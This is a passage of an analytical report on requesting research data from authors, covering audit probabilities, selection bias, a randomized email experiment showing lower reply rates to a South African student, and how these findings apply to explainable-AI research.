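Suppose an auditor wants to recheck ten papers that offer their data on request, and each request succeeds with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. On average, the auditor gets two datasets. The chance of getting none is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. The chance of getting at least five is only 3%, and the auditor would have to write to about 50 authors to expect ten datasets. To have a 95% chance of getting even one, the auditor would need to ask for 14.

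Treating the requests as independent makes the auditor's prospects look better, because one person often holds the data for several papers, as the owner of the wiped laptop did. If one person held all ten datasets and sent either all or none, the auditor would still receive two on average, but would have an 80% chance of getting nothing.

The datasets that arrive may also be unrepresentative. Boosen and colleagues cite research by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues that links authors' willingness to share data with stronger evidence and more accurate reporting of statistics. Suppose 30% of papers contain a serious error, and authors share their data for 25% of the sound papers and 8% of the faulty ones. About 20% of requests then succeed, but only 12% of the papers whose data arrive contain an error. An auditor who reported 12% as the error rate would make the field look much more reliable than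 it is. Sending more requests would not help, because the additional datasets would be selected in the same way. Auditors should therefore report how many authors they asked and how many sent nothing.

### 16,000 requests from two invented students

Public files are equally available to everyone who can reach the website, but researchers who share data on request can see who is asking. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the requester's identity affects the response. The current version of their paper includes an experiment in which they sent 16,000 requests for data in January and February 2026.

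The researchers selected articles from 2022 to 2024 in *Nature*, *Nature Communications*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Scientific Reports* whose data availability statements contained the words "upon request". They sent each corresponding author one email from an invented doctoral student, either James Whitfield from England or Kabelo Molefe from South Africa. Each student had a profile picture, and the email gave his name, country and university.

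The researchers also varied three other details. The university was in England or South Africa, and it ranked either around 150th in the world or below 1,000th. The four universities were Exeter, Wolverhampton, Cape Town and the Free State. The student wanted the data for either a journal article or a course project. Two options for each of the four details made 16 versions of the email, and the researchers randomly assigned 1,000 articles to each version. Authors who were busy, helpful or without their data should therefore be about equally common in every group, so a difference in replies too large for chance must come from the email.

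About 13,500 emails reached a mailbox. The other 16% bounced, although the articles were at most about four years old. Two people independently classified each reply as positive, conditional or negative. A reply was positive if the author sent the data, explained where to find them or forwarded the email to someone who had them. It was conditional if the author first asked for credentials, more information or a message from the student's supervisor. Refusals, reports of lost data, and demands for money or co-authorship were negative. The two readers almost always agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.964).

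The next table shows the share of delivered emails that got a reply. The last column gives the change in the odds of a reply, with 95% intervals, calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors of Ibrahim and colleagues' simplest model.

| Comparison | Reply rates | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| South African student instead of English | 12.1% against 14.7% | −21% (−28% to −13%) |
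| University in South Africa instead of England | 12.5% against 14.4% | −15% (−23% to −6%) |
| Low-ranked university instead of high-ranked | 12.4% against 14.5% | −16% (−24% to −8%) |
| Journal article instead of course project | 13.5% against 13.3% | +2% (−8% to +12%) |

The student's identity and the university's country and rank each affected the chance of a reply, but the purpose had no measurable effect. A second model, which accounts for the recipient's field and career, gives similar results, with reductions of 22%, 20% and 16% for the first three rows. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the university mattered more for one student than for the other.

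Together, the three disadvantages are substantial. According to the counts in the appendix, the English student at Exeter got a reply to 16.4% of his emails, and the South African student at the Free State to 9.7%. The first would have to write to about six authors for each reply, the second to about ten. (The appendix lists fewer replies in total than the main text, 1,632 instead of 1,813, but it shows a similar gap between the students, with 11.2% against 14.2%.)

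Spam filters don't seem to explain the gap. As far as the tracking software could tell, recipients opened 53% of the South African student's emails and 49% of the English student's, so most of the gap arose after people had read the emails. Among those who replied, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in how helpful they were to the two students. About 94.5% of all replies were positive, and one of the exceptions came from an author who asked for 1,000 US dollars in cryptocurrency.

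The experiment can't separate the effects of race and nationality, because the students' names, photographs and countries changed together. It also compares only two invented students, both men, whose Gmail addresses may have made some recipients suspicious. Established professors might get more replies, and the gap between two of them might be larger or smaller.

Ibrahim and colleagues also conclude that about 88% of authors who promise data on request fail to deliver. This probably overstates the failures. The team stopped counting replies a week after sending the last emails, so recipients had between one and five weeks to answer, and many authors in Tedersoo's study took longer than two weeks. On the other hand, the positive replies include forwarded emails that may not have produced any data. The short deadline matters less for the comparison between the students if both students' emails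 went out over the same dates.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that the problem isn't limited to data. In 2025, the researchers sent 18,000 requests for paywalled articles from invented students at three American universities. The German student got replies to 14.8% of requests, the Nigerian student to 11.4% and the Pakistani student to 10.8%. Unlike in the data experiment, the university's rank had no significant effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that authors may see sending an article as a small favour but look at the university when asked for data because they worry more about who will use it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. For example, only the data experiment included universities outside the United States.

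The 16,000 emails also make it easier to compare fields, since every author received almost the same message. Authors in the life sciences had about 30% higher odds of replying than authors in the health sciences. This supports the idea that the low rate in medicine is partly due to the field and not only to how Gabelica and colleagues asked.

### Do answers from authors help?

Contacting authors can be very useful when they respond. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes one researcher's attempt to re-implement 255 papers without their code. For 50 papers, he wrote to the authors with questions and recorded whether they answered. The first row of the table is based on his totals.

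| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 139 (68%) |
| They replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| They didn't reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |

Raff's success rate was 85% when authors replied and 4% when they didn't, a gap far too large to be chance. A reply predicted success better than any other feature he examined. He was asking for explanations, which an author can often give from memory. Sending a dataset takes more work, so we can't tell from his 52% reply rate how many of the same authors would have shared their data.

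The replies may not have caused the reproductions to succeed. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers and keep better records, which would make their work easier to reproduce even without their replies. Authors who know that a result is fragile may prefer not to answer. Raff suggests that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

He also chose which authors to contact, often because something in the paper was unclear or missing. He reproduced 68% of the other papers without any contact (first row), compared with 23 of the 50 papers (46%) whose authors he contacted, which suggests that the other papers were easier. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that writing to authors reduces the chance of success. It is also risky to attribute the whole difference between 85% and 4% to getting a reply.

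A fair test would start with papers that a team is already stuck on. The team would randomly choose half of the papers, write to their authors, and compare that whole half with the other half, whether or not the authors replied. Comparing only the papers whose authors replied would bring back the original problem.

Some replies help. One gave Eriksson and colleagues the correct pixel limit, which fixed an error they could not have found by careful reading.

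### How much applies to explainable AI

The two reproduction attempts described earlier are the closest evidence here on how authors in explainable AI respond to requests. Wang and Wang supplied the missing setting, and Lei and colleagues posted part of the code for LICO after an email but sent no written reply. Even if both count as successes, the failure rate could be as high as 78%, by the same formula that applies to findings repeated with several seeds. Both requests were for code or settings, not for data the teams had promised on request.

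Research on medical uses of machine learning is somewhat closer to explainable AI research than the psychology and software studies are. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Germaine, Healy and Egan that reports a lack of data sharing in studies using machine learning to predict diabetes in pregnancy, despite their data availability statements. But those studies depend on patient records, while many explanation papers use public photographs or texts.

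This difference could make requests in explainable AI more successful, since deletion scores for public photographs, for example, need no consent form. It could also help that many of the papers are recent. But requests could fail because the student who ran the experiments has moved to a company, a shared computing cluster has automatically deleted old files, or an employer owns the trained weights. Results from other fields don't show which of these effects is stronger, so they don't justify predicting that 7%, 20% or 27% of requests for heatmap scores will succeed.

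The practical causes of failure carry over to explainable AI much better, since people change jobs and lose files in every field. Losing a file can be worse there, because authors who lose a trained network usually can't recreate it on a new computer. The published heatmaps would then describe a network that no longer exists. An author who offers files on request should at least store them where a colleague can reach them and give a contact address that doesn't depend on one employer.

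The unequal treatment in the email experiment could also occur in explainable AI, since authors in that field also see the requester's name and university. The size of any gap is unknown. A gap would matter most for students and for researchers at less famous universities, who may have no personal contacts to ask instead.

A team could measure the success rate directly without much difficulty. It could collect explanation papers that offer weights, scores or data on request, write to the authors, send one reminder and wait 60 days. It should record separately whether the authors replied, whether the files arrived and whether the files reproduced the published numbers. If the true success rate is near 20%, about 250 requests would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.
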